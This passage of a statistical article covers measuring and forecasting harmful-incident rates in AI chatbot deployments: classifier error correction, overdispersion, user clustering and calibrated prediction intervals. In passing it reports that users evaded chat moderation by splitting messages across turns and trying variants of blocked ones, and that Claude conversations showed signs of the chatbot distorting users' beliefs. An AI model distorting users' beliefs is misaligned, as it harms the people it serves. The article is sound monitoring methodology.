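This result depends on Tasche's target being the realised rate of the sample that produced the estimate. If that sample happens to contain many positive items, the classifier flags more items, so the estimate and the realised rate rise together. The realised rate of a future batch is not linked to the estimate in this way.

The variance of the flagged share makes the difference precise. It splits into

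r(1 − r) = ps(1 − s) + (1 − p)f(1 − f) + p(1 − p)(s − f)².

The terms with s(1 − s) and f(1 − f) come from classifier mistakes on individual conversations. The last term comes from chance variation in how many incidents the sample contains, and it contributes exactly p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the corrected estimate. That contribution is an error if the target is the underlying rate. If the target is the sample's own realised rate it is no error at all, because the target has moved by the same amount. For the sample's own realised rate, the error variance is therefore

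Var(p̂) − p(1 − p)/n.

A future batch of m conversations adds its own independent scatter, as it did with perfect labels, and the error variance is

Var(p̂) + p(1 − p)/m.

A confidence interval is therefore wider than necessary for the target Tasche tested, and too narrow for a future batch. His binomial step added a variance of p(1 − p)/n where it should have subtracted it. He recognised that this step probably exaggerated the variance, because the estimate and the test sample depend strongly on each other. For an independent second sample of 50, however, adding that variance is correct, so the prediction intervals he found unnecessary are close to the ones a forecaster would need.

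The lengths of his intervals can be used to estimate roughly how well the confidence intervals would have done on that task. With the strong classifier, 90% confidence intervals from samples of 50 would contain the share of positives in a second sample of 50 only 81 to 83% of the time. With samples of 500 and exactly known error rates, adjusted classify and count would still reach only about 82%, because the error in the estimate and the scatter in the next sample shrink together as the samples grow. With the weak classifier the figure is 88%, so the distinction between confidence and prediction intervals matters less when the classifier is poor.

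The same comparison can be made for AI incidents. A prediction interval for the true rate of a future batch is wider than the confidence interval by a factor of

√(1 + p(1 − p)/(m × Var(p̂))).

The table gives this factor for a sample of 100,000 conversations with the error rates used above. The validation sets in the first three rows also contain 100 incidents.

| Harmless conversations in the validation set | Standard error, per 100,000 | Factor, next batch of 1,000 | Factor, next batch of 10,000 | Factor, next batch of 100,000 |
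|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 112 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 37.6 | 2.13 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| 100,000 | 17.5 | 4.17 | 1.62 | 1.08 |
| Error rates known exactly | 13.4 | 5.38 | 1.95 | 1.13 |
| No classifier errors | 7.1 | 10.05 | 3.32 | 1.41 |

These figures rely on a normal approximation, which is poor in the top row, where the validation set would contain only about one false positive. Even so, with a modest validation set and a large future batch, uncertainty about the false-positive rate is so great that the future scatter adds almost no width. In this example, the extra width is under 5% once the future batch is about four times as large as the harmless part of the validation set, provided the validation set is much smaller than the sample.

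Tasche's advice therefore gives nearly the right interval for many large deployments, but not for the reason he gives. It fails for a customer with a small batch, and it becomes less accurate as developers measure their classifiers better. If people check every flagged conversation, the standard error is 7.6 and the factor for a batch of 100,000 rises again to 1.36.

His threshold of 50 items is not meaningful at these rates either, because at 50 incidents per 100,000 conversations, a sample of 50 contains no incident 97.5% of the time. Even with 5% positives, when the weak classifier was used with the basic version of adjusted classify and count, 52 of the 100 estimates in the confidence-interval runs were 0 or 1.

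### Which rate the method estimates

Tasche criticised Keith and O'Connor's *Uncertainty-aware generative models for inferring document class prevalence* (2018) for calling its prediction intervals confidence intervals. Keith and O'Connor trained classifiers on 2,000 labelled reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews for each of 500 businesses on Yelp. They defined the true value as the actual share among the business's reviews, which is a realised rate. One of their methods simulated the label of every review and so estimated the realised rate. Their preferred method calculated a distribution for the underlying rate, but they scored both methods against the realised rate.

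Ignoring uncertainty about the classifier probably did more damage than mixing the targets. When the training reviews had the natural share of positives, the best of the nominal 90% intervals had only 45% coverage, and the label-simulating method had 28%. That method assumes that the classifier's probability for each review is correct and that the errors are independent, so its interval narrows as the number of reviews grows. But if a classifier is too favourable to every review, adding more reviews does not cancel the error. Keith and O'Connor recognised this weakness and found lower coverage for businesses with more reviews, though their preferred method had the same problem.

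Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, a paper they have since revised, put both targets into one model. Their method, Precise Quantifier, works as follows:

1. Sort the classifier's scores into bins, by default eight, each with an equal number of validation items.
2. Estimate what share of positive items and what share of negative items falls into each bin. These shares are uncertain, because the validation set is finite.
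3. Find the underlying rates that could explain how many unlabelled items fall into each bin, and describe them with a probability distribution.
4. For each plausible underlying rate, simulate how many items in each bin are positive, and add up the results to get the realised rate of the sample.

Step 4 uses the scores of the actual sample, so it keeps the link between the estimate and the sample that Tasche's binomial step left out. Igiraneza and colleagues call the interval for the realised rate a prediction interval, but it is again an interval for the sample already collected. To forecast a future batch, a developer would stop at step 3 and draw a binomial count with m trials for each plausible underlying rate.

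They tested the method on simulated scores like Tasche's and on other datasets, including ones on antibody resistance in HIV and online reviews. In the simulations, its 90% intervals had adequate coverage and were narrower than those of every competing method when the classifier was fairly strong or the validation set was more than half the size of the test sample. That advantage tended to disappear with relatively small validation sets. On two of the review datasets, with 250 validation items and 1,000 test items, maximum likelihood with bootstrapping did at least as well.

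In incident monitoring, the validation set is usually small. A developer might have 10,000 labelled conversations and ten million unlabelled ones. Most of the tests also varied the share of positives from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point, so a rate of 0.05% falls between the two lowest values, 0 and 1%. Separating the targets explicitly is useful however rare the incidents are, but the evidence for narrower intervals comes from much more common events.

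### When the classifier's error rates change

All these corrections assume that the classifier's scores for incidents, and its scores for harmless conversations, are distributed the same way in the deployment data as in the validation set. The proportions of the two classes can differ. Tasche built this condition into his simulations and restricted his conclusions to cases where it clearly holds. A new chatbot version can break it, for example by giving harmful answers in a subtler style or by more often discussing dangerous subjects harmlessly.

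*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper are similar, and corrects the result with error rates from a labelled set. Its bootstrap resamples whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are related, and redraws the error rates each time. But the labelled set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the study had to assume that the same error rates applied to those pairs, an assumption it describes as plausible but untested.

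Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied comparisons between models in which the assumption fails. He summarises a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is s − f, and shows that an error from sharing validation data between models grows in proportion to 1/J. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. In that subject, a comparison using shared error rates gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive.

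Fiedler recommends checking that J is high and similar for both models, but that check is too weak for rare incidents. If an update raises the false-positive rate in the running example from 0.1% to 0.12%, J falls only from 0.899 to 0.8988. Yet if the developer keeps using the old error rates, its corrected estimate will rise from 50 to 72 per 100,000 with no change in the number of incidents. No standard interval formula includes this error. To catch it, the developer would need to label enough conversations from the new version to detect a change of 0.02 percentage points. Labeling 25,000 harmless conversations would not be enough to do this reliably, because the standard error of the false-positive rate would also be about 0.02 points.

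### Forecasting the true rate or the next report

Many of these difficulties disappear if the aim is only to predict what share the same classifier will flag next time, because its mistakes are part of that share. As long as s, f and the underlying rate stay the same, the flagged share behaves like any other yes-or-no rate, with prediction variance r(1 − r)(1/n + 1/m), and the forecast needs no validation set. OpenAI forecast misbehaviour rates in this way, using fixed graders.

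A corrected figure is also easier to predict than the true rate if the developer corrects both reports with the same validation set. Any error in the estimated false-positive rate shifts both figures equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The table shows approximate 95% intervals for the next 100,000 conversations, based on a first sample of 100,000 and a validation set of 10,000 harmless conversations and 100 incidents.

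| Forecast | Central value, per 100,000 | 95% prediction interval, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the same classifier will flag | 145 | 112 to 178 |
| Corrected figure, same validation set | 50 | 13 to 87 |
| True realised rate | 50 | 0 to 125 |

A developer could publish the first forecast, find it correct every week, and still know little about how many users encountered a harmful output. If the underlying rate halved to 25 per 100,000, the expected flagged share would fall only from 145 to about 122 per 100,000, well inside the interval. Switching to a classifier with half the false-positive rate would lower the flagged share to 95, outside the interval, even if the chatbot had not changed.

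## What happens when the underlying rate differs between batches

All the intervals so far assume that conversations are independent and that every batch has the same underlying rate. Real incident counts usually vary more than those assumptions imply, which statisticians call overdispersion. Part of the excess comes from clustering inside a batch, as when one user causes a dozen incidents. The rest comes from changes that raise or lower the rate for the whole batch, such as a model update. Larger batches average out the clustering but not the batch-wide changes, so a developer with ten million conversations a week can still predict next week's incident rate badly.

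### Why incident counts vary so much

A few people often account for most of a behaviour. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, classified 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models through a free website. About 34% of the conversations asked for fiction, but 2% of the people who asked for it produced more than 80% of those conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted one conversation per user, the share asking for fiction fell to 7.1%. Most products probably have a milder concentration, since Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that heavy users are far more common in WildChat than among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

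Fiction is mostly harmless, but abuse can be concentrated in the same way. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that a small number of users on the gaming platform sent most of the harmful chat messages that got past moderation. Users' methods included splitting a message over several turns and trying variants of a blocked one.

Coordinated misuse produces bursts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified two spam campaigns among 228,684 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where people can also post automatically through agent accounts. The campaigns peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. If a similar burst caused 5,000 incidents in the running example's week of ten million conversations, it would double that week's count.

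News and fashions can change what many users ask for at once. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that about 65% were sexualised. The sampling error of that estimate is under one percentage point, but it could not be used to predict the rate in the following weeks, because the social network X limited Grok's image generation on 8 January and tightened the rules again soon afterwards.

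A new model can change what users ask about, as well as the answers they get. Among the ChatGPT users in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), programming was 52% less common as a topic with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, while roleplay was 186% more common and mental health 19% more. Some of these differences may be due to the passage of time rather than the model.

The causes of a change in the rate are hard to separate, even with good data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined over 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. These signs became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models at about that time, but the increase took several months, so the releases alone cannot explain it. High-risk topics also became more popular,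 but the rate rose within those topics too.

The mix of users can also change. Hicke and Tomlinson found that simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of Bing Copilot tasks over six months of 2024. They also followed about 12,000 individual users, whose habits barely changed. The overall trend came from new users who wanted different things. Such a shift can change an incident rate substantially, because rates differ greatly between topics. In one week of Claude conversations, *Who's in Charge?* found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

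### Clustering inside a batch

Suppose the 100,000 conversations in the running example come from 10,000 users with ten conversations each. Each user has a 0.5% chance of being a repeater. Repeaters produce an incident in one conversation out of ten on average, and everyone else produces none. The expected count is still 50, but the actual count now depends on how many repeaters the batch includes, so it varies more than a binomial count.

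The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For k uses per user it is

1 + (k − 1)r,

where r is the correlation between two uses by the same person. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, takes the formula from Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For rare incidents, r has a simple meaning: it is almost exactly the chance that a second conversation contains an incident, given that another conversation by the same user did. Here r is 0.1 and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Dividing the sample size by 1.9 gives an effective sample of about 52,600 independent conversations, and the 95% confidence interval widens from about ±14 to ±19 per 100,000.

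Anglin simulated bootstrapped 95% intervals that treated texts from the same person as independent. With about three texts per person and a correlation of about 0.1 between them, the intervals had about 92% coverage. With 30 texts per person and the same correlation, the design effect would be 3.9, which implies coverage of about 68%.

When people contribute unequal numbers of texts, Anglin follows Kish in using the average number per person for k. This is risky for chatbot data. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 users have 400 conversations each and the rest have about two each. The average is still ten per user, but most conversations come from users with 400. Averaging over conversations instead of users gives the correct k for the formula, about 320. The design effect is then about 33, so the effective sample is only about 3,000 conversations.

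The count would depend mainly on a few people. On average, one of the 200 heavy users is a repeater, and each repeater causes about 40 incidents. There is a 37% chance of no repeaters, which gives a count of about 10, and a similar chance of exactly one, which gives about 50. With two or more repeaters, the count is about 90 or higher.

Clustering matters much less when the developer checks a small random sample of conversations from a busy week. If users have ten conversations a week and the developer checks 1% of them, it will rarely check two from the same person, and the design effect is about 1.01. Clustering doesn't matter for estimating the past week's realised rate, because a random sample of conversations represents the week no matter who had them. The design effect matters most for complete counts and for single customers whose staff use the chatbot heavily.

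### Changes that affect a whole batch

Now let the underlying rate differ from batch to batch, with an average of p and a standard deviation of T. The batch's own underlying rate may be above or below p, which contributes a variance of T². Chance scatter around that rate contributes almost exactly p(1 − p)/m, as before. The variance of the realised rate of a batch of m conversations is therefore

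T² + p(1 − p)/m.

The second term vanishes as m grows, but the first does not. Clustering by user multiplies only the second term, so its effect also becomes small once a batch contains enough different users. The table shows the standard deviation of the realised rate, per 100,000, when p is 50 and T is 15. At these values, about two-thirds of batches have an underlying rate between 35 and 65.

| Batch size (m) | Chance scatter alone | Total | Share of the variance due to T |
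|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70.7 | 72.3 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 7.1 | 16.6 | 82% |
| 1 million | 2.2 | 15.2 | 98% |
| 10 million | 0.7 | 15.0 | 99.8% |

The two terms are equal at about 22,000 conversations. Beyond that size, most of the variation comes from differences between batches, and increasing the batch from one million to ten million conversations hardly reduces it.

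The design effect gives the same result if we treat the whole week as one cluster. With T at 15, the correlation between any two conversations in the same week is only 0.000045, which is far too small to notice by comparing conversations, but across ten million conversations it multiplies the variance by about 451.

Toxicologists have long dealt with this problem because they compare each new group of untreated control animals with control groups from earlier studies. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed multinomial data with application to historical controls* (Budig, Schaarschmidt and Menssen, 2026) attributes the extra variation between studies to differences in staff, environment and batches of animals. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (Menssen, Dammann and colleagues, 2024) describes two models for such counts. The quasi-Poisson model multiplies the chance variance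 by a constant, like a fixed design effect, so the variance of the rate still shrinks to zero in large batches. The negative-binomial model adds a term that grows with the square of the expected count. Dividing by the square of the batch size turns that term into the constant T² in the variance of the rate.

Menssen and colleagues point out that the quasi-Poisson and negative-binomial models agree when all batches are the same size. Data from twelve equally large weeks therefore cannot show which model is right, but the choice matters when the next batch is a different size. Suppose weekly rates from batches of ten million have a standard deviation of 15. For a batch of 100 million, the quasi-Poisson model predicts a standard deviation of about 5, while the negative-binomial model still predicts 15. The negative-binomial model is safer for a large deployment because news events and model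 updates affect all users, however many there are.

A single batch is not enough to estimate T. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and found signs in 48 per 100,000 that a user had adopted a false belief because of the chatbot. The 95% confidence interval, 45 to 52, allows only for binomial variation. If T were 15 for this behaviour, the 95% range for another week of the same size would be about 6 to 90. That range is wide partly because the December week may itself have been unusual.

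### Twelve weeks of complete records

Suppose the company correctly labels every conversation for 12 weeks, at ten million conversations a week. The average rate is 50 incidents per 100,000 conversations, and the underlying rate varies between weeks with a standard deviation of 15 per 100,000. The company knows the realised rate for those 12 weeks exactly, so any interval must be for another quantity, such as the long-run average rate or the rate in a future week.

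Pooling all 120 million conversations and assuming a constant incident probability gives a standard error of 0.2 per 100,000 and a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4. This interval would be right if the rate never changed, but the weekly rates have a standard deviation of 15 per 100,000, far more than the 0.7 that binomial variation alone would produce.

To account for the weekly variation, the company can treat the data as 12 observations, one for each week. The standard error of their average is 15/√12, or 4.3. Because the company estimates the standard deviation from only 12 values, it multiplies the standard error by 2.20, from Student's t distribution, instead of 1.96. The confidence interval for the long-run average rate is then the observed average ± about 9.5.

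Next week's rate will differ from the long-run average by its own weekly deviation. The prediction interval is therefore

2.20 × 15 × √(1 + 1/12) ≈ 34

per 100,000 on each side, or from about 16 to 84. Some 98% of future weeks would fall outside the pooled interval of ±0.4, and more than half would fall outside the interval of ±9.5.

A prediction interval is too narrow if the rate varies from week to week and the formula includes only binomial variation. For these data, such an interval would be ±1.4, and about 93% of future weeks would fall outside it. The prediction interval is √13, or 3.6, times as wide as the confidence interval whether or not the rate is stable, because in both cases 12 past weeks are used to predict one future week. Including the weekly variation makes both intervals about 24 times as wide.

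A hundred times as many conversations per week would shrink the pooled interval to ±0.04 but leave the prediction interval and the interval for the long-run average almost unchanged. A full year of weekly data would narrow the interval for the long-run average to about ±4.2. The prediction interval would narrow only to about ±30, because next week's rate would still vary as much as any other week's.

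These figures treat the weeks as independent. If users keep their habits, as Hicke and Tomlinson found, neighbouring weeks will probably resemble each other. Twelve similar weeks contain less information about the long-run average than 12 independent ones, so ±9.5 may be too narrow. T also has to be estimated from real data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT traffic often varied more within one model's deployment than between one deployment and the next.

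A developer may be able to explain part of the variation between batches. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* discusses charts on which the disease rates of many small areas fall outside the limits expected from chance alone. It treats this as a sign that analysts do not fully understand the disease, and recommends looking for missing explanatory variables before correcting for it statistically. For a chatbot, those variables might include the topic mix, the model version and the share of new users.

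However, a factor that explains past variation narrows the prediction interval only if the company knows that factor in advance. If the topic mix accounted for half of the variance between weeks, knowing next week's mix could shrink the interval from ±34 to about ±24. The company can know when it will update its model, but it can't predict when a celebrity craze will change the topics users ask about.

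### Small and large batches, stable and variable rates

The table compares the two intervals for the next batch, using the same 12 weeks of records. All figures are 95% intervals per 100,000. The right-hand column assumes that T is 15 for batches of both sizes.

| | Stable underlying rate | Variable underlying rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small next batch (10,000) | Confidence 49.6 to 50.4; prediction 10 to 100. Chance scatter separates them. | Confidence 40 to 60; prediction about 10 to 110. Chance scatter still causes most of the difference. |
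| Large next batch (10 million) | Confidence 49.6 to 50.4; prediction 48.6 to 51.4. The difference rarely affects a decision. | Confidence 40 to 60; prediction 16 to 84. Variation between batches separates them. |

Confidence and prediction intervals are interchangeable in practice only when the next batch is large and the rate is stable. For a small batch, even substantial variation in the underlying rate raises the prediction interval's upper limit only from 10 incidents to about 11.

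However, using the same T in both rows probably understates T for the small batches if they are individual customers and the large ones are weeks of the whole service. One customer may run a coding tool and another a relationship advice service, while a week of the whole service averages over every kind of user.

### Changes that neither interval covers

Both intervals still depend on past and future batches coming from the same process, an assumption that Menssen and colleagues call strong but necessary. When the intervals include weekly variation, that process can contain changes. If the 12 weeks included three routine system-prompt updates, the prediction interval partly accounts for a fourth of similar size, but not for the company's first model that can operate a user's computer or a new product aimed at schoolchildren. Williams and colleagues similarly do not regard their own forecasts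 as evidence of robustness to step-changes in what models can do.

For a new model, a developer could use earlier model launches as the batches instead of weeks, but would have far fewer of them. With four earlier launches, a 95% prediction interval extends about 3.6 standard deviations on each side of the mean, compared with 2.3 for 12 weeks. The interval is still valid only if the new launch resembles the old ones.

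Changing the incident definition can change the reported rate, and so can changing the classifier. *ShareChat* (2025) applied two automated toxicity detectors to conversations from five chatbot platforms. Depending on the detector, between 3.0% and 5.8% of conversations contained a toxic response, so switching detectors could nearly double the rate. Budig and colleagues list changed diagnostic criteria as one reason comparisons with old control groups can be biased.

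A developer that still has the old conversations can fix this problem by relabeling them under the new definition and recalculating the past rates, but often it will not have them. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so *Who's in Charge?* had to study trends in the conversations that users had rated.

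## How to compute a prediction interval from past reporting periods

A developer with several comparable reports can use them to estimate how much its incident rate varies between batches. It needs the incident count and the number of conversations checked for each past period, and every period must use the same incident definition and classifier. The developer first tests whether the rates vary more than chance would explain and estimates the size of any excess. It then calculates a prediction interval for a next batch of a stated size and compares that interval with later results.

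### Eight invented weeks

The counts in this table are invented. In each week the company checks a random 100,000 conversations, and every label is correct.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 41 | 62 | 38 | 55 | 70 | 33 | 47 | 54 | 400 |

The pooled rate p̂ is 400 in 800,000, or 50 per 100,000. If the underlying rate never changed, the weekly counts would have a standard deviation of about 7.1, but their actual standard deviation is 12.6. Pearson's chi-squared statistic tests whether chance could explain the difference:

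X² = Σ (yₕ − nₕp̂)² / (nₕp̂(1 − p̂)),

where yₕ is the incident count in period h and nₕ is the number of conversations checked. With a constant underlying rate, X² would on average be one less than the number of periods, or 7. Here it is 22.2, and chance alone would produce a value that high only about 0.2% of the time.

A weaker test result would not have shown that the rate was stable. A test at the usual 5% level would miss this much excess variation about a quarter of the time with eight weeks of data, and about 60% of the time with three. It is therefore safer to estimate the excess variation and include it in the interval regardless of the test result.

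Dividing X² by 7 gives a dispersion factor φ of 3.2, so the counts have 3.2 times the variance that binomial variation would produce. If the estimate is below 1, analysts usually raise it to about 1, because an incident in one conversation is unlikely to make incidents less probable in others from the same batch. Subtracting the binomial variance of 50 from the counts' observed variance of 158 leaves 108, the variance of the underlying rates. Their standard deviation, T, is therefore √108, or 10.4 per 100,000.

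For a ninth week of 100,000 conversations, the error variance is 158 × (1 + 1/8) = 178, so the standard error is 13.3. With eight weeks of data, the t multiplier is 2.36, and the prediction interval is 50 ± 31.6, or about 18 to 82.

Low counts have a longer tail above the average than below it, so it is better to multiply and divide than to add and subtract. The factor is

exp(2.36 × 13.3/50) ≈ 1.88,

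and the interval becomes 27 to 94 per 100,000. This is the same as calculating the interval for the logarithm of the rate and converting back. A review of how often breathlessness has various causes and outcomes, *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, did almost the same with the logarithm of the odds, because most of its proportions were close to 0 or 1.

If the company had assumed a constant underlying rate, its prediction interval would have been 35 to 65. Two of its eight weeks, with 33 and 70 incidents, fall outside that range.

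### A constant multiplier or a beta-binomial model

The calculation for week 9 was simple because the next batch had the same size as the past ones. For any other size, the answer depends on how the excess variation changes with batch size. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed binomial endpoints* (Menssen and Rathjens, 2024) describes two models for yes-or-no data, which correspond to the quasi-Poisson and negative-binomial models for counts. The quasi-binomial model has a constant multiplier, φ, so the count in a batch of m conversations has the variance

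φ × mp(1 − p).

In the beta-binomial model, each batch draws its own underlying rate from a beta distribution, and its count then varies binomially around that rate. The variance is

mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between two conversations in the same batch. For past batches of n conversations each, φ = 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so in the example ρ is about 0.000022.

For other batch sizes, the models give different forecasts from the same eight weeks of data. The table shows the standard error for predicting the next batch's rate, which includes the uncertainty in the average.

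| Size of the next batch | Constant multiplier, per 100,000 | Beta-binomial, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.0 | 25.1 |
| 100,000 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 1 million | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| 10 million | 4.6 | 11.3 |

For a batch of ten million conversations, the 95% prediction interval is 40 to 62 per 100,000 with a constant multiplier and 29 to 85 with the beta-binomial model. The beta-binomial interval is wider because only in that model does the variance never fall below T², however large the batch. In a small batch, the constant multiplier gives the wider interval because it still triples the variance, while the correlation in the beta-binomial model adds little when there are few pairs of conversations.

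A developer whose past batches differ widely in size can use the data to help choose a model. If the rates of its largest batches vary far more than expected by chance, and roughly as much as those of its medium-sized batches, the beta-binomial model describes the data better.

### Why two standard deviations are not enough

Many laboratories set limits at the average plus or minus two standard deviations of past results. For rare events, these limits can look accurate but be badly placed. Suppose a customer has 10,000 conversations a month and averages five incidents, with a variance of 15, about three times the binomial variance. The standard deviation is 3.9, so the limits are −2.7 and 12.7, even though the number of incidents can't be negative.

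No month can fall below the lower limit. If the counts follow a negative-binomial distribution, 4.9% of months will exceed the upper limit, about twice the intended 2.5%. Total coverage is then almost 95%, but every month outside the interval has unusually many incidents. The upper limit should be 15.

Menssen and Rathjens found this pattern in simulations of animal and cell experiments. With at least 20 past groups, limits of two standard deviations often had close to 95% coverage, but when the distribution was skewed, the misses were mostly above the upper limit. With fewer groups of 50 animals or a stronger skew, total coverage fell as low as about 85%.

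Another common shortcut is to use the lowest and highest past results as limits. If all batches come from the same process, the next result has a 2/(k + 1) chance of falling outside the range of the k earlier results, ignoring ties. That chance is 22% after eight weeks and 2% after 100, so the range's coverage depends on the number of past results.

### Bootstrap calibration

Max Menssen, a biostatistician, and his co-authors developed a method for toxicologists that handles both the skew and the shortage of past control groups. It replaces 1.96 with two multipliers, one for each limit, and finds them by simulation:

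1. Estimate the average rate and the excess variation from the past data.
2. Use these estimates to simulate thousands of artificial histories, each with the same number and sizes of past batches as the real one. Simulate a next batch for each history.
3. Estimate the rate and the excess variation again from each artificial history, and calculate a lower limit with a trial multiplier.
4. Adjust the multiplier until 97.5% of the artificial next batches are at or above their lower limits. Find the multiplier for the upper limit in the same way.
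5. Use the two multipliers with the estimates from the real data.

Step 3 accounts for the uncertainty that comes from a short record, because eight artificial weeks will often give a poor estimate of the variation that produced them. The separate searches in step 4 allow for skew.

Menssen and Rathjens applied the method to deaths among male mice in ten control groups of 50. Average mortality was 27.6%, and φ was 1.31. Their calibrated quasi-binomial interval for the next group was 6 to 22 deaths. A standard control chart, which ignores excess variation, gave 8 to 20. The multipliers, calculated from the published limits, were about 2.1 for the lower limit and 2.3 for the upper.

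For the beta-binomial interval, the multipliers were only about 1.8 and 2.0, probably because the printed formula treats all past groups as one large cluster, which overstates the uncertainty in the average. Calibration offsets this with smaller multipliers, but using the formula by hand with 1.96 would give too wide an interval for independent groups. For equal past batches of n conversations and N conversations in total, the variance of the average rate should be p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/N. The table of batch sizes above uses this variance.

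### How well the calibrated intervals performed

The simulations for yes-or-no data covered 168 combinations of settings, with 5, 10, 20 or 100 past groups. For each combination, Menssen and Rathjens generated 5,000 artificial data sets and 5,000 future results, and calibrated every interval with 10,000 bootstrap samples. Some settings imitated cancer studies with 50 animals per group, and others imitated a test for chromosome damage that examines 18,000 cells per group, with event rates as low as 0.1%.

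The cell settings match incident monitoring more closely, since 18,000 cells at 0.1% give 18 expected events. With low to moderate excess variation, coverage in those settings was close to 95% even with five past groups. With groups of 50 animals, it took about ten past groups to reach similar coverage, because the rate measured in a small group is imprecise. The standard control chart's coverage fell below 20% in the settings with the most excess variation.

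Menssen and colleagues had run a similar study for Poisson counts, such as bacterial colonies in a dish, using 36 combinations of the average count, the dispersion and the number of past groups. Simple prediction intervals, which include the excess variation but use 1.96 as the multiplier, had less than 95% coverage when the data were overdispersed and there were fewer than 20 past groups. The calibrated intervals came close to 95% with only five past groups. In a real data set with a long record of 66 control groups, calibration mainly shifted the interval upwards, from 8–42 colonies to 10–45.

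They also simulated patients monitored for between half a year and 50 years. Calibrated upper limits had coverage near 95% even when the wrong one of the two models was fitted. But the future patients' monitoring times came from the same range as the past ones. A developer that samples 100,000 conversations a week and wants a forecast for ten million is extrapolating far outside its past range, so its choice of model can still matter.

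In these simulations, the software often failed to fit the negative-binomial model when events were very rare and there were few patients. In the worst setting, it succeeded for only about a quarter of the data sets. The constant-multiplier model did not have this problem. A developer with few periods and low counts may therefore have to estimate T by subtraction, as in the example.

Developers often report several categories of incident at once. If a company publishes separate 95% intervals for ten independent categories, the chance that at least one result falls outside its interval is about 40%. Budig and colleagues extended the calibration so that all the results fall inside their intervals about 95% of the time. They tested it with three, five or ten categories and groups of 10 to 500 animals. The most reliable versions adjusted the limits for each category separately, because counts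 are skewed upwards in a rare category and downwards in a dominant one. Even these versions captured all the results only about 75% of the time in some settings with ten categories, five or ten past groups, and ten animals per group. A developer with several categories that are usually empty should probably combine them before forecasting.

Menssen's free software package for the statistical language R, documented in *Prediction Intervals* (Menssen, 2025), calculates the calibrated intervals for binomial and Poisson data.

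### The formula used in meta-analysis

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine trials of one treatment that were done in different places. They usually report an average effect with a confidence interval, but a doctor elsewhere needs to know what the effect might be in another setting. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) proposed the prediction interval

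μ̂ ± t × √(T² + SE²),

where μ̂ is the estimated average, SE is its standard error, T is the standard deviation of the true effects between studies, and t comes from Student's distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom for k studies. The formula assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the use of k − 2 ad hoc, and some later users prefer k − 1.

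*Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) uses seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps as an example. The average change in symptom score was −0.51 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of −0.96 to −0.07, so the treatment helped on average. The standard error was 0.227 and T² was 0.148. With k − 1 = 6 degrees of freedom, the prediction interval was −1.60 to 0.58, so the treatment could do harm in some settings. Among 479 statistically significant meta-analyses with measurable differences between studies, 72.4% had a prediction interval that included the possibility of no effect.

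The Higgins formula, applied to the logarithm of the rate in the eight invented weeks, gives about 29 to 87 per 100,000. This is narrower than the earlier 27 to 94 because the formula predicts the next week's underlying rate and leaves out the chance scatter in the next sample, which matters mainly for small batches. Higgins and colleagues chose to leave out this scatter because it depends on the size of a study that nobody has yet designed.

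### Laney's control chart

Factories and hospitals use control charts to spot unusual results in a series. The ordinary chart for proportions, the p-chart, sets limits with the binomial variance alone. David Laney's p-prime chart widens the limits by the amount of scatter in the past data. Menssen and colleagues give the version for counts, and for proportions the limits are

p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄)/m) × σ_z.

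Here p̄ is the average past rate, and σ_z is the standard deviation of the past z-scores. A period's z-score is its rate minus p̄, divided by that period's binomial standard deviation. If the rates have only binomial variation, σ_z is about 1 and the chart reduces to the ordinary one.

For the invented weeks, σ_z is 1.66, and the limits for another 100,000 conversations are 15 to 85 per 100,000. The 3 in the formula is meant to give 99.7% coverage, so these limits should be wider than the 95% prediction interval, but their upper limit is below that interval's upper limit of 94. The chart's limits are symmetric and don't account for the uncertainty in estimates from only eight weeks.

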